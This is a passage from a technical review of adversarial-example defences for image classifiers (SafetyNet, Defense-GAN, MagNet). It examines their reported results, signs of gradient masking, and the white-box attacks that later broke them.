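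DeepFool was the hardest attack to detect. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between labels, and repeats until the label changes. Because it stops there, it disturbs the activations relatively little. It evaded the detector more easily on ImageNet, where 1,000 labels were available. It was much weaker when it had to reach a label outside the classifier's top five predictions for the original image.

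### SceneProof

Lu and colleagues also built SceneProof, an application meant to let people prove that a photograph shows a real scene. The user submits a photograph with a depth map, which records the distance to each point in the picture, and a classifier checks whether the two agree. Photographs are easy to edit, but depth maps are harder to edit convincingly, and an edited map must also match the photograph.

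The real examples were recordings of living rooms and bedrooms from a depth camera. To make fake ones, Lu and colleagues swapped depth maps between photographs, inserted rectangular regions, shifted or rescaled the depth map, or used a program to estimate depth from the photograph. They focused mainly on attackers who try to make a fake pair look real and can change only the depth map.

For the Type II attack, Lu and colleagues used gradient descent against the classifier and detector together. The table gives the percentage of fake scenes each system accepted as real. The percentages come from a random sample of 3,200 test pairs that also included real scenes.

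| Attack | Classifier alone | Older subnetwork | SafetyNet on fc7 | SafetyNet on three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Type I, gradient | 32.8 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Type II, gradient | 32.8 | 26.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| Type II, transferred from a retrained VGG19 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The Type I attack had almost no effect on the fc7 detector. The Type II attack raised its error from 9.7 to 16.3 percent and the older subnetwork's from 8.4 to 26.3 percent, so SafetyNet was harder to fool with this attack. With no attack, the fc7 detector rejected 9.4 percent of real scenes that the classifier had labelled correctly. The subnetwork rejected 10.2 percent, so SafetyNet did not gain its advantage by rejecting more real scenes.

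The attack in the last row of the table is less favourable to SafetyNet. Lu and colleagues retrained a VGG19 network on adversarial examples labelled as fake, attacked it, and submitted the resulting images to SafetyNet. The version that reads three layers accepted 17.2 percent of these fakes, compared with 13.2 percent when the attacker had full access to SafetyNet. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so a good attack with full access should not do worse. Athalye and colleagues list such a reversal as a sign of masked gradients. Lu and colleagues noted that transferred attacks had defeated other networks with hidden gradients.

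The gradient attack was also weak against the classifier alone, which had no detector to hide its gradients. It raised the share of fakes accepted as real only from 16.3 to 32.8 percent. This may be partly because the attack could change only the depth map. But changes to depth could have a large effect, since the same attack raised the share of real scenes the classifier rejected from 0.6 to 55.3 percent. Presumably it is easier to spoil the match between a photograph and its depth map than to create one.

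Another table in the paper gives quite different figures for the undefended classifier, which accepted 8.2 percent of unattacked fakes and 66.9 percent of attacked ones on the whole test set. A random sample of 3,200 pairs should not differ this much from the whole set, and Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The whole-set figures are for Type I attacks and a pair of detectors, one on fc7 and one on the layer before it. The pair rejected 88.9 percent of the attacked fakes that the classifier had accepted, which left about 7.4 percent of all attacked fakes undetected. Lu and colleagues give no Type II results for the whole set, so it is unknown how SafetyNet would have done if the joint attack had been equally effective against the classifier.

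SafetyNet also reports results for five kinds of fakes that were absent from training and had no adversarial changes. On average, 17.3 percent passed as real, slightly more than under the Type II attack on the fc7 detector. This average weights each kind equally, although two of them together supplied only 84 of the 4,431 images. Weighted by the number of images, the rate is about 7 percent. Among the three larger kinds, heavily JPEG-compressed fakes passed most often, at about 12 percent.

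### The smoothed attack

To get usable gradients for the Type II attack, Lu and colleagues replaced each threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. They also increased σ to widen the SVM's kernel. They say the smoothed detector can approximate the real one poorly, and think this is probably why the attacks tended to fail.

The real and smoothed codes can differ considerably. Suppose a ReLU's output a is 0.9, just below a threshold of 1, and the sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(−5(a − 1))). The real code is 0, but the smoothed code is about 0.38. If the stored code has a 1 for each of 20 such ReLUs, they add 20 to the real squared distance but only 7.7 to the smoothed one. An attacker searching with the smoothed detector can therefore find an image that seems to match a natural code but that the real detector rejects.

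Athalye and colleagues avoid much of this problem by running the image through the real defence and using the smooth replacement only when working backwards to compute the gradient. The gradient is still inexact, but each step starts from the real defence's output. When they used the replacement in both directions instead, the attack on one defence failed and the attack on another was many times less effective. Lu and colleagues' description suggests that they used a smooth replacement in both directions, which would make theirs the weaker kind of attack.

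The smoothed attack still raised the fc7 detector's error, from 9.9 percent under the Type I attack to 16.3 percent, so even a rough approximation gave the attacker some useful information about the detector.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The supplement to the SafetyNet paper reports Type II attacks on ordinary image classification and introduces a second test, which rejects an image if the classifier is unsure of its label. Lu and colleagues divide the second-highest label probability by the highest, so if the classifier gives "dog" 60 percent and "cat" 15 percent, the ratio is 0.25. They reject images with a ratio above 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.5 on ImageNet.

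This confidence-ratio test rejects 7.22 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 10.98 percent of clean ImageNet images. These figures exclude any clean images that only the SVM rejects. The table shows undetected errors as a percentage of all attacked images. The ℓ0 attack limits how many values change, and "top-5 DeepFool" must make the classifier choose a label outside its original top five.

| Dataset and attack | SafetyNet | SafetyNet with ratio test | Subnetwork | Subnetwork with ratio test |
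|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | 19.73 | 9.86 | 20.73 | 19.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 18.70 | 7.32 | 12.30 | 11.57 |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 6.86 | 3.41 | 1.89 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.01 | 8.32 | 96.24 | 35.39 |
| ImageNet, ℓ0 | 25.15 | 23.19 | 70.52 | 52.56 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 26.40 | 15.05 | 36.43 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign | 12.97 | 8.26 | 21.25 | 12.16 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.26 | 2.32 | 100.00 | 4.49 |
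| ImageNet, top-5 DeepFool | 30.08 | 15.52 | 42.24 | 21.99 |

SafetyNet had fewer undetected errors than the subnetwork against every attack on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, without the ratio test, the subnetwork did better against the ℓ2 and fast gradient sign attacks. SafetyNet's largest advantage on CIFAR-10 was against DeepFool, where it had 22 percent undetected errors and the subnetwork had 96 percent.

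The DeepFool comparison may not be a true Type II test, because DeepFool probably produced almost the same images for both detectors without adapting to either. It fooled the classifier on 96.24 percent of CIFAR-10 images whichever detector it was supposed to evade. The average confidence was nearly identical, at 73.71 and 73.72 percent, and the ratio test rejected exactly 63.22 percent in both cases. The other CIFAR-10 attacks gave different results for the two detectors.

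Lu and colleagues also write that Metzen's group had not studied Type II attacks, but that group had tested one, the joint attack. Lu and colleagues do not mention training the subnetwork against such attacks, so they probably compared SafetyNet with the weaker version of that detector.

The undetected-error rate can also be low because the attack rarely changes the label. The next table shows all four outcomes of the ℓ2 attack on SafetyNet with CIFAR-10, as percentages of attacked images.

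| Label | System's decision | Result | SVM only | SVM and ratio test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | Undetected error | 18.70 | 7.32 |
| Wrong | Rejects | The detector stops the attack | 10.90 | 22.29 |
| Right | Accepts | The system answers correctly | 51.16 | 42.23 |
| Right | Rejects | The system gives no answer | 19.23 | 28.17 |

The 18.7 percent undetected-error rate is low mainly because the attack fooled the classifier on only 29.6 percent of images. Of those, 63 percent got past the SVM. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack fooled two early detectors and their CIFAR-10 classifiers together on every image.

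The attacks on ImageNet were stronger. The ℓ2 attack fooled the classifier on 95.3 percent of images, and about 28 percent of those got past the SVM. This is better evidence that the detector itself stopped attacks, though the strength of that evidence still depends on how well the attacks searched for images the SVM would accept.

An attacker who tried all five ImageNet attacks on each image would cause undetected errors on 23 to 64 percent of images, even with the ratio test. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the attacks succeeded on the same images.

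### Confidence and detectability

Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a trade-off. Changing an image enough to get a confident wrong label makes the activation pattern more abnormal, so the SVM is more likely to detect it. If the attacker stops just past the boundary between two labels, the pattern stays closer to normal, but the classifier's confidence is low and the ratio test can reject the image.

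The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Images from the ℓ2 attack on SafetyNet had an average top-label probability of 69 percent, compared with 95 percent for clean images, and the ratio test rejected 54 percent of them. The same type of attack on the subnetwork produced images with an average top-label probability of 97 percent. The ratio test rejected only 5.5 percent of those, so it added little to the subnetwork's protection.

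The ℓ0 attack on ImageNet is an exception. Its images had an average top-label probability of 77 percent, close to the 82 percent for clean images. The ratio test rejected only 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of clean images. Adding the test cut undetected errors only from 25.15 to 23.19 percent.

Sabour and colleagues' experiment also suggests that an attacker can avoid the trade-off. Only the output layer comes after fc7, so if an altered image's fc7 activations are close enough to those of a confidently labelled natural image, its label probabilities will be close too. The attacker could then have both a confident wrong label and a normal-looking activation pattern. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether the match could be close enough to reproduce SafetyNet's code.

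An attacker who knows about the ratio test can also aim to pass it. The ratio of two label probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

p₂ / p₁ = exp(z₂ − z₁)

A ratio of at most 0.25 therefore means that the top logit exceeds the next by at least ln 4, or about 1.39. For the ImageNet threshold of 0.5, the gap must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If a Carlini-Wagner attack reached its goal with the confidence parameter κ set to 1.4, the resulting image would pass the ratio test on CIFAR-10 but would still have to pass the SVM.

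The attacks in the supplement do not seem to have targeted the ratio test. Against SafetyNet, each attack fooled the classifier on the same share of images with and without the test, apart from rounding. For the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, that share was 29.6 percent. This suggests that Lu and colleagues generated the images once and applied the ratio test afterwards. If so, the improvement from 18.70 to 7.32 percent was measured against an attacker who did not know about the ratio test, which is half of the defence.

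Lu and colleagues did not publish their code or say how they chose the rounding thresholds, so other researchers could not repeat these tests on the original system. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) therefore built their own version of SafetyNet and attacked it successfully without using its gradients.

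## Defense-GAN: rebuilding the input and measuring the difference

SafetyNet inspects the activations that an unmodified image produces. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) instead replaces each image with the closest match that a generative model can produce, and classifies the match. The size of the difference between the image and its match can also serve as a detector's score.

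### The generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, its latent vector, into an image. The discriminator D sees real training images and generated ones and learns to tell them apart, while G learns to produce images that D mistakes for real. In the original version, D outputs the probability that an image is real, and the networks compete over

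min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E is the average over real images x or random vectors z. Defense-GAN uses a variant, the Wasserstein GAN, which drops the logarithms:

min_G max_D E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

D now gives a score instead of a probability, and a constraint limits how quickly the score can change as the image changes. The largest difference D can produce between the average scores for real and generated images then measures the distance between their distributions. Samangouei and colleagues chose this variant because its training is more stable.

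Defense-GAN uses only G after training. The set of all images G can produce, called the generator range, is a thin, curved surface in the space of possible images, because z contains far fewer numbers than an image has pixels. The defender trains G only on clean images, and so doesn't need to assume which attack an adversary will use.

### From image to label

To find the closest image in the generator range, the system has to solve

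min_z ‖G(z) − x‖²

There is no formula for the answer, so Defense-GAN searches by gradient descent. It draws R random latent vectors and improves each of them L times:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇_z‖G(zₜ) − x‖²

Here η is the step size. The image and the network weights stay fixed, and only z changes. Of the R resulting vectors, the system keeps the one with the smallest error, z*, and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. Most of the original tests use L = 200 and R = 10, or 2,000 gradient steps per image.

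Defense-GAN restarts the search because the error has many local minima. A search that begins at a vector for a 3 may settle on the 3 that looks most like the input, even if the input is an 8.

Defense-GAN works with an existing classifier, but the defender can also train the classifier on rebuilt images. The two versions had similar accuracy in most MNIST tests. The Defense-GAN figures below are for the version trained on rebuilt images, except those from Samangouei's later work.

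### Why a perturbation might not survive

A good generator should reproduce clean images almost exactly. Samangouei and colleagues cite an earlier result that the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero during training, provided both networks have enough capacity and the generated distribution converges to the real one. The result covers only clean images, and they "hypothesize" that rebuilding will also remove an adversarial perturbation.

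Suppose, as a simplification, that a clean image x lies in the generator's range, and that the range near x is a flat k-dimensional surface in n-dimensional space. Any perturbation δ is the sum of a part along the surface, δ∥, and a part perpendicular to it, δ⊥. Rebuilding finds the point on the surface closest to x + δ, which is x + δ∥, so it removes δ⊥ and keeps δ∥. If δ points in a random direction, δ∥ has on average k/n of δ's squared length. For k = 100 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 13 percent of the squared length, or 36 percent of the length. But attackers choose the direction, and rebuilding removes none of a perturbation that lies entirely along the surface.

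The real generator's range cannot match the clean images perfectly either. If natural images of 0s and 1s form separate groups, a continuous generator that produces both must also produce images in between that are neither. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, make this precise for latent vectors drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. If the mixture has fewer Gaussians than the data has well-separated groups, a continuous generator cannot reproduce the right number of high-density regions. It must give high density to some points where real data is rare, and the search can return one of these points.

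They tested this on points along two-dimensional curves, using reversible generators rather than GANs. They moved each point 0.2 away from its curve and used the search to bring it back. With an ordinary generator, the recovered points were on average 0.65, 1.52 and 0.70 away from the originals on three datasets, farther than the perturbation had moved them. Giving the generator a separate Gaussian for each class reduced these distances to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18. Some of the improvement may be due to the search, which started separately on each class's curve for this generator.

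Colour photographs are a harder test of whether clean images survive rebuilding. In *Invert and Defend*, a follow-up by a team that included two of Defense-GAN's designers, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) found that Defense-GAN cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95 to 44 percent. Rebuilding removed the perturbations along with much of what made the images recognisable, so attacks on the classifier alone made almost no further difference, with accuracy at 43 percent under the fast gradient sign method and 44 percent under a Carlini-Wagner attack.

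The squared pixel distance is partly to blame, because the rebuilt image closest in pixels does not always best preserve the object. In another CIFAR-10 test, with a simpler generator, Lin and colleagues compared the usual random starts with a start chosen by an encoder, a network trained to estimate z from the image. The random starts gave a mean squared error of 0.03, but the classifier was right on only 44 percent of the rebuilt images. The encoder's start gave a larger error, 0.08, but the classifier was right on 59 percent.

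### One search, two decisions

Defense-GAN's detector rejects an image if

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

for some threshold θ. Samangouei and colleagues tested it separately from the classifier, and their accuracy figures involve no rejection. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, put both parts into one procedure, "Invert and Classify". It searches for z*, rejects the image if G(z*) is too far from x, and otherwise returns the classifier's label for G(z*). They described it only to develop an attack against it and did not recommend using it.

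Both decisions depend on the same z*. In the flat-surface picture, the classifier receives x + δ∥ and the detector's score is ‖δ⊥‖². The score therefore leaves out δ∥, the only part of the perturbation that reaches the classifier and can change the label.

This suggests how to beat both at once. If an altered image x′ is itself in the generator's range, its smallest possible reconstruction error is zero. A perfect search returns x′, the detector accepts it, and the classifier receives it unchanged. The attack succeeds if x′ is also within the perturbation budget and the classifier mislabels it. Defense-GAN does not make such a mistake less likely, because the classifier behind the projection is as vulnerable as before, as *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) points out. Attacks through the generator test how often these images exist close to real ones.

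In practice, the search might miss x′ and return an image that the classifier labels correctly, or one far enough from x′ to trigger the detector. Search errors can therefore stop some attacks, but they also distort some clean images.

### How many steps and restarts

The table shows how accuracy, in percent, changes with L when R = 10. "Attacked" images come from a fast gradient sign attack on a substitute model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing.

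| L | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 40.4 |
| 50 | 95.7 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 44.1 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 48.1 |
| 200 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 51.2 |
| 400 | 98.7 | 93.3 | 94.9 | 51.3 |
| 800 | 99.3 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 55.2 |
| 1600 | 99.6 | 90.8 | 96.4 | 53.4 |

Accuracy on clean images keeps rising with L, but accuracy on attacked MNIST images peaks at L = 400 and then falls. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the fall to the search matching the attacked image x + δ rather than the clean image x. With enough steps, the rebuilt image begins to copy the perturbation as well as the digit. Stopping early is therefore part of the defence, and the best L depends on the dataset and presumably on the attack.

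The accuracy figures for clean Fashion-MNIST images are surprisingly high. The best undefended classifier in the paper reached 93.5 percent, and rebuilding an image should not normally make it easier to label. The paper does not give the undefended accuracy of the classifier used for this table. Lin and colleagues later measured 81 percent accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST images with Defense-GAN and 92 percent without it.

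Restarts had a larger effect. With L = 100, a single start gave 70.4 percent accuracy on clean MNIST images and 53.3 percent on attacked ones. Twenty starts raised these to 99.7 and 94.6 percent. Twenty starts of 100 steps also did better on attacked images than 10 starts of 200, which reached 92.1 percent with the same total of 2,000 gradient steps.

If each starting point had an independent 70 percent chance of leading to the right label, and the system always kept a correct result when it had one, five starting points would give 99.8 percent accuracy on clean images. The actual accuracy was 95.2 percent, so some images must be hard to rebuild from most starting points, or the result with the smallest error must sometimes show the wrong digit.

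### Accuracy under attack

In the black-box tests, the attacker had 150 clean images and could get labels from the defended system. The attacker used these to train a substitute model, then attacked the substitute with the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation limit of 0.3. That limit is nearly ten times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, and Samangouei and colleagues note that people also have trouble recognising Fashion-MNIST images with this much noise.

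Across eight combinations of classifier and substitute, the attack left undefended MNIST classifiers with 21–81 percent accuracy. Defense-GAN raised this to 88–94 percent. It helped much less on Fashion-MNIST, raising accuracy from 21–51 percent to 37–59 percent. Defense-GAN removed smaller perturbations more easily. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 and L = 400, accuracy was 98.6 percent on MNIST and 88.4 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

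Adversarial training on fast gradient sign images with the same budget did better than Defense-GAN in four of the eight combinations on MNIST and six of the eight on Fashion-MNIST. But the accuracy of adversarial training varied much more, and fell as low as 11 percent on MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues did not compare Defense-GAN with adversarial training that uses PGD, which is stronger.

In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the classifier, the generator and the random starting vectors. The next table compares Defense-GAN's accuracy, in percent, under black-box and white-box fast gradient sign attacks with a budget of 0.3. The black-box columns give a range because the attacker used two substitutes.

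| Classifier | MNIST, black-box | MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.4–93.1 | 98.8 | 47.9–58.6 | 87.9 |
| B | 88.4–90.6 | 95.6 | 37.2–49.4 | 62.9 |
| C | 92.2–93.6 | 98.9 | 48.7–52.9 | 89.6 |
| D | 91.6–92.7 | 98.0 | 40.1–57.8 | 87.5 |

The white-box attacker, who had full knowledge, did worse in every row than the attacker who knew less, by as much as 47 percentage points. SafetyNet's results had a similar reversal, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign of masked gradients. The white-box columns therefore don't measure Defense-GAN's accuracy against a competent white-box attacker.

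Lin and colleagues got a stronger result from a simpler attack. They computed the fast gradient sign perturbation on the classifier alone, then submitted the perturbed image to the whole system, including Defense-GAN. Accuracy fell to 83 percent on MNIST and 34 percent on Fashion-MNIST. They write that attacks on such a system as a whole had previously been "either not considered or not successful" because the gradients were hard to compute.

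The other white-box results need the same caution. Defense-GAN kept 91.6 to 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST under a Carlini-Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues also tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that they reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and classified by gender. With only two restarts, accuracy was 90 to 93 percent under the fast gradient sign method and a variant with a random first step, compared with about 95 percent for undefended classifiers on clean images. Accuracy fell to 75 to 82 percent under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

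### The detection curves

To test the detector, Samangouei and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of every MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test image and of its attacked version. They plotted the detection rate against the false-positive rate for all values of θ. They made all the attacked images for this test by applying the fast gradient sign method to a substitute model.

Detection improved as L and R increased, and R, the number of restarts, again mattered most. A poor search leaves a large reconstruction error even for a clean image, so the image looks adversarial. With small perturbation budgets, it was hard to detect attacks without rejecting many clean images.

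The triangle inequality explains this last result. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can change an image's distance from the generator range by at most r. If the distances of clean images vary by more than r, no threshold can separate clean images well from attacked ones. The fast gradient sign attack at a budget of 0.3 moves an MNIST image by up to 0.3 × √784, or 8.4, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack on undefended MNIST classifiers needed an average of about 2. The original curves therefore include attacks that are unusually easy to detect and omit the attack most likely to evade the detector.

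Lin and colleagues tested other attacks, but scored each image by comparing the classifier's last hidden features for x and G(z*) instead of their pixels. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Defense-GAN's search on Fashion-MNIST, the area was 0.96 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.78 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.65 and 0.68, respectively.

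They argue that detection and purification make up for each other's weaknesses. The Fashion-MNIST results fit this, since the fast gradient sign attack was easy to detect but left only 34 percent accuracy, while the Carlini-Wagner attack was harder to detect but left 80 percent. However, neither attack was designed to get around the defence. Neither paper counts undetected errors, so it is unknown how well the two parts would have worked together even against these attacks.

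### MagNet

An earlier system, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), combined the same two parts more fully. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input through a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder trained on clean digits should copy a clean digit well and an unusual image badly. MagNet first runs one or more detectors, which reject an image x if its copy AE(x) is too different from x. If every detector accepts the image, another autoencoder, the "reformer", rebuilds it and the classifier labels the result. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set each detector's threshold to reject at most 0.1 percent of clean validation images.

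For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's label probabilities for x and AE(x). When the classifier is confident about both, the probabilities can be nearly equal even if the logits differ, so these detectors divide the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before computing probabilities. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives logits of 20 and 0 for x, and 10 and 0 for AE(x). The probability of the first label is above 0.9999 in both cases. After the logits are divided by 10, it is 0.88 for x and 0.73 for AE(x).

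Meng and Chen count an attacked image as a success if MagNet either rejects it or labels it correctly. By this measure, MagNet succeeded on at least 92 percent of MNIST images and 76 percent of CIFAR-10 images under each of ten attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not MagNet. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4 to 99.1 percent on MNIST and from 90.6 to 86.8 percent on CIFAR-10.

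They also varied the confidence parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The reformer repaired most low-confidence images, which had small perturbations, and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones. On CIFAR-10 the defense did worse at intermediate confidence, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors did not yet work well, but its overall success rate stayed above 80 percent. An attacker would naturally choose an intermediate confidence setting.

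MagNet looks much weaker in the Defense-GAN paper. Its accuracy on MNIST was 46 to 76 percent under the black-box attacks and 2 to 19 percent under the white-box ones. But Samangouei and colleagues describe only a reformer for this baseline and do not mention a detector. A fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.3 makes the kind of large change that MagNet relies on its detectors to catch. Meng and Chen's own fast gradient sign tests on MNIST went no higher than 0.01, at which the undefended classifier was still 91 percent accurate. The two papers' figures for MagNet are therefore a poor basis for comparing it with Defense-GAN.

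MagNet failed against attackers who knew its parameters. In a test with the detectors removed, attacks on a known reformer cut accuracy to almost zero. Meng and Chen then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each use, which raised accuracy to about 81 percent. This is roughly the accuracy to expect if the attacker has to guess which autoencoder will be used. An image made for one autoencoder almost always fooled that one, while accuracy with each of the other seven was about 92 percent, and 7/8 of 92 percent is about 81 percent. The attacker in this test did not try to fool all eight at once.

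Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did try something similar. They did not know the defender's autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own and minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′)

ℓ_c adds up the classifier's loss on each reformer's output, and ℓ_d adds up the amounts by which the score of x′ exceeds each detector's threshold. The attackers set their own detectors to reject 1 percent of clean images, ten times the defender's rate on MNIST, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the defender's too. The attack succeeded on 99 percent of MNIST images and every CIFAR-10 image. MagNet increased the mean ℓ2 distance between the original and adversarial images from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

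An attacker who knows nothing about MagNet can still have more success against it by using a different measure of distance. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined attacks that keep the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, small. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against these attacks than against ℓ2 attacks.

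Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, which purifies an image with one pass through a GAN-trained network. The purified images were further from the originals than the adversarial images had been, with a mean distortion of 5.8 compared with 4.3. Samangouei and colleagues argue that Defense-GAN is more robust than MagNet because it searches for z* instead of computing it in one pass, so an attacker has no simple gradient to follow.

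### Costs and stated limits

The search is slow. On one GTX Titan X graphics card, rebuilding an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image with R = 10 took 0.17 seconds at L = 50 and about 0.68 seconds at L = 200. At 0.68 seconds each, the 10,000 test images take nearly two hours. Running time grows in proportion to L, but restarts can run in parallel, so increasing them from 1 to 20 at L = 200 raised the running time by only about half. Samangouei and colleagues consider these times acceptable for most applications.

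Defense-GAN identifies training as a greater concern, because GANs are hard to train and a poor one lowers accuracy on clean and attacked images alike. The number of search steps, L, and the number of restarts, R, are also difficult to choose without knowing the attack. Lin and colleagues later called the search "extremely slow" and said that each dataset and generator needed careful tuning. Starting from an encoder's guess removed the need for restarts and raised clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 44 to 66 percent, still far below the undefended classifier's 95 percent.

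Samangouei and colleagues argue that the long search also adds security, because a white-box attacker has to trace the gradient back through all L steps. As evidence, they report that classifier A's accuracy under the white-box fast gradient sign attack was 98.8 percent at L = 200 and 94.7 percent at L = 25. But short searches also rebuild clean images badly. Another classifier's accuracy on clean MNIST images was 92.7 percent at L = 25, so classifier A's lower accuracy may reflect poor reconstruction rather than a more effective attack.

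## White-box attacks on Defense-GAN

Two groups found ways to attack Defense-GAN without tracing gradients back through its whole search for z*. Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy on MNIST to 55 percent, and Jalal and colleagues later cut it to 3 percent with the same perturbation budget. Both groups measured only how often the system gave the wrong label, not whether the detector would have accepted the images.

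### Differentiating through the search

To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how the rebuilt image G(z*) changes when the input x changes. Every search step uses x, so the effect accumulates. If Jₜ is the derivative of zₜ with respect to x, differentiating the search step gives

Jₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Jₜ + 2ηG′(zₜ)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, G′ is the generator's derivative, and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the reconstruction error with respect to z. The last term is the effect of x at step t, and each later step multiplies it by another factor of I − ηH.

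If z were a single number, this factor would also be a single number. If the factor were 0.9 at every step, an effect from 100 steps earlier would shrink to about 0.00003 of its original size. If it were 1.1, which can happen where the error curves downwards, the effect would grow about 14,000-fold. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, compare the problem to that of training recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly apply the same network to its own output.

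Shrinking alone would do little harm in this one-number example. With a constant factor of 0.9, the last 50 steps contribute more than 99 percent of the correct derivative. Growth is worse, because a few steps through a badly curved region can outweigh all the others. The restarts add another difficulty, because the system keeps only the best of ten results. A tiny change in x can change which result it keeps, and the rebuilt image then changes abruptly.

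Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, give a different reason for weak gradients. Many inputs share the same closest generated image, so they expect the derivative of the rebuilt image to be "very small almost everywhere". That claim is too strong, because if the generated images form a flat surface, rebuilding keeps any change along that surface. With 128 latent numbers, an attacker could still change the rebuilt image in 128 independent directions.

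### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can prevent an attacker from getting useful gradients. The defence can include a step with no correct gradient, such as SafetyNet's rounding. It can behave randomly, so that a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Or it can chain so many computations together that gradients vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues place Defense-GAN in this third group.

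They also list five signs that an attack has failed only because it lacked a good gradient. The table shows how these signs apply to Defense-GAN's original MNIST tests.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Defense-GAN's original tests |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | More steps should find something at least as good | Unclear |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can | Present |
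| An attack with no limit on distance sometimes fails | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else | Present |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Following gradients should be the better search | No test |
| A much larger budget barely helps | A larger budget includes every smaller change | No white-box test |

The clearest sign that the white-box attacks were too weak is that black-box attacks reduced accuracy more for all four classifiers, with the same budget, search steps and restarts. A white-box attacker could have used the same substitute models, so classifier A's true white-box accuracy cannot be much above its lower black-box result of 91.4 percent, which is well below the reported 98.8 percent.

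The Carlini-Wagner attack usually failed too, even though it has no distance limit. An attacker could therefore replace a 3 with a clean picture of an 8, so in nearly all these cases the search failed to find an adversarial image that exists. Bad gradients may not be the only cause, because Samangouei and colleagues ran the attack for only 100 steps and fixed the constant c at 100, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for a suitable c.

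The comparison of one-step and iterative attacks is less informative. The iterative Carlini-Wagner attack did slightly worse than the one-step attack on classifier A but better on classifier B, and the two attacks measure distance differently.

### Searching inside the generator range

Athalye and colleagues first avoided the search by looking for a latent vector instead of changing pixels. Suppose a system computes f(g(x)) and g is hard to differentiate. If the attacker has a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), then it is enough to compute the gradient of f(h(z)). For an ideal version of Defense-GAN, h is the generator, because a perfect search would return any generated image unchanged. The attack minimises

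‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. It starts from the latent vector whose image is closest to x and takes 50,000 steps, which takes less than a minute per image. Each step differentiates through the generator only once.

This attack succeeded on every image. The mean ℓ2 distance from the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier, an increase of 46 percent. (In the paper's per-pixel units, these are 0.0027 and 0.0019.) Some of the extra distance probably comes from moving the image into the generator's range, since real digits do not lie exactly inside it. MagNet had raised the distance on MNIST by 37 percent, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would not be much more robust than MagNet.

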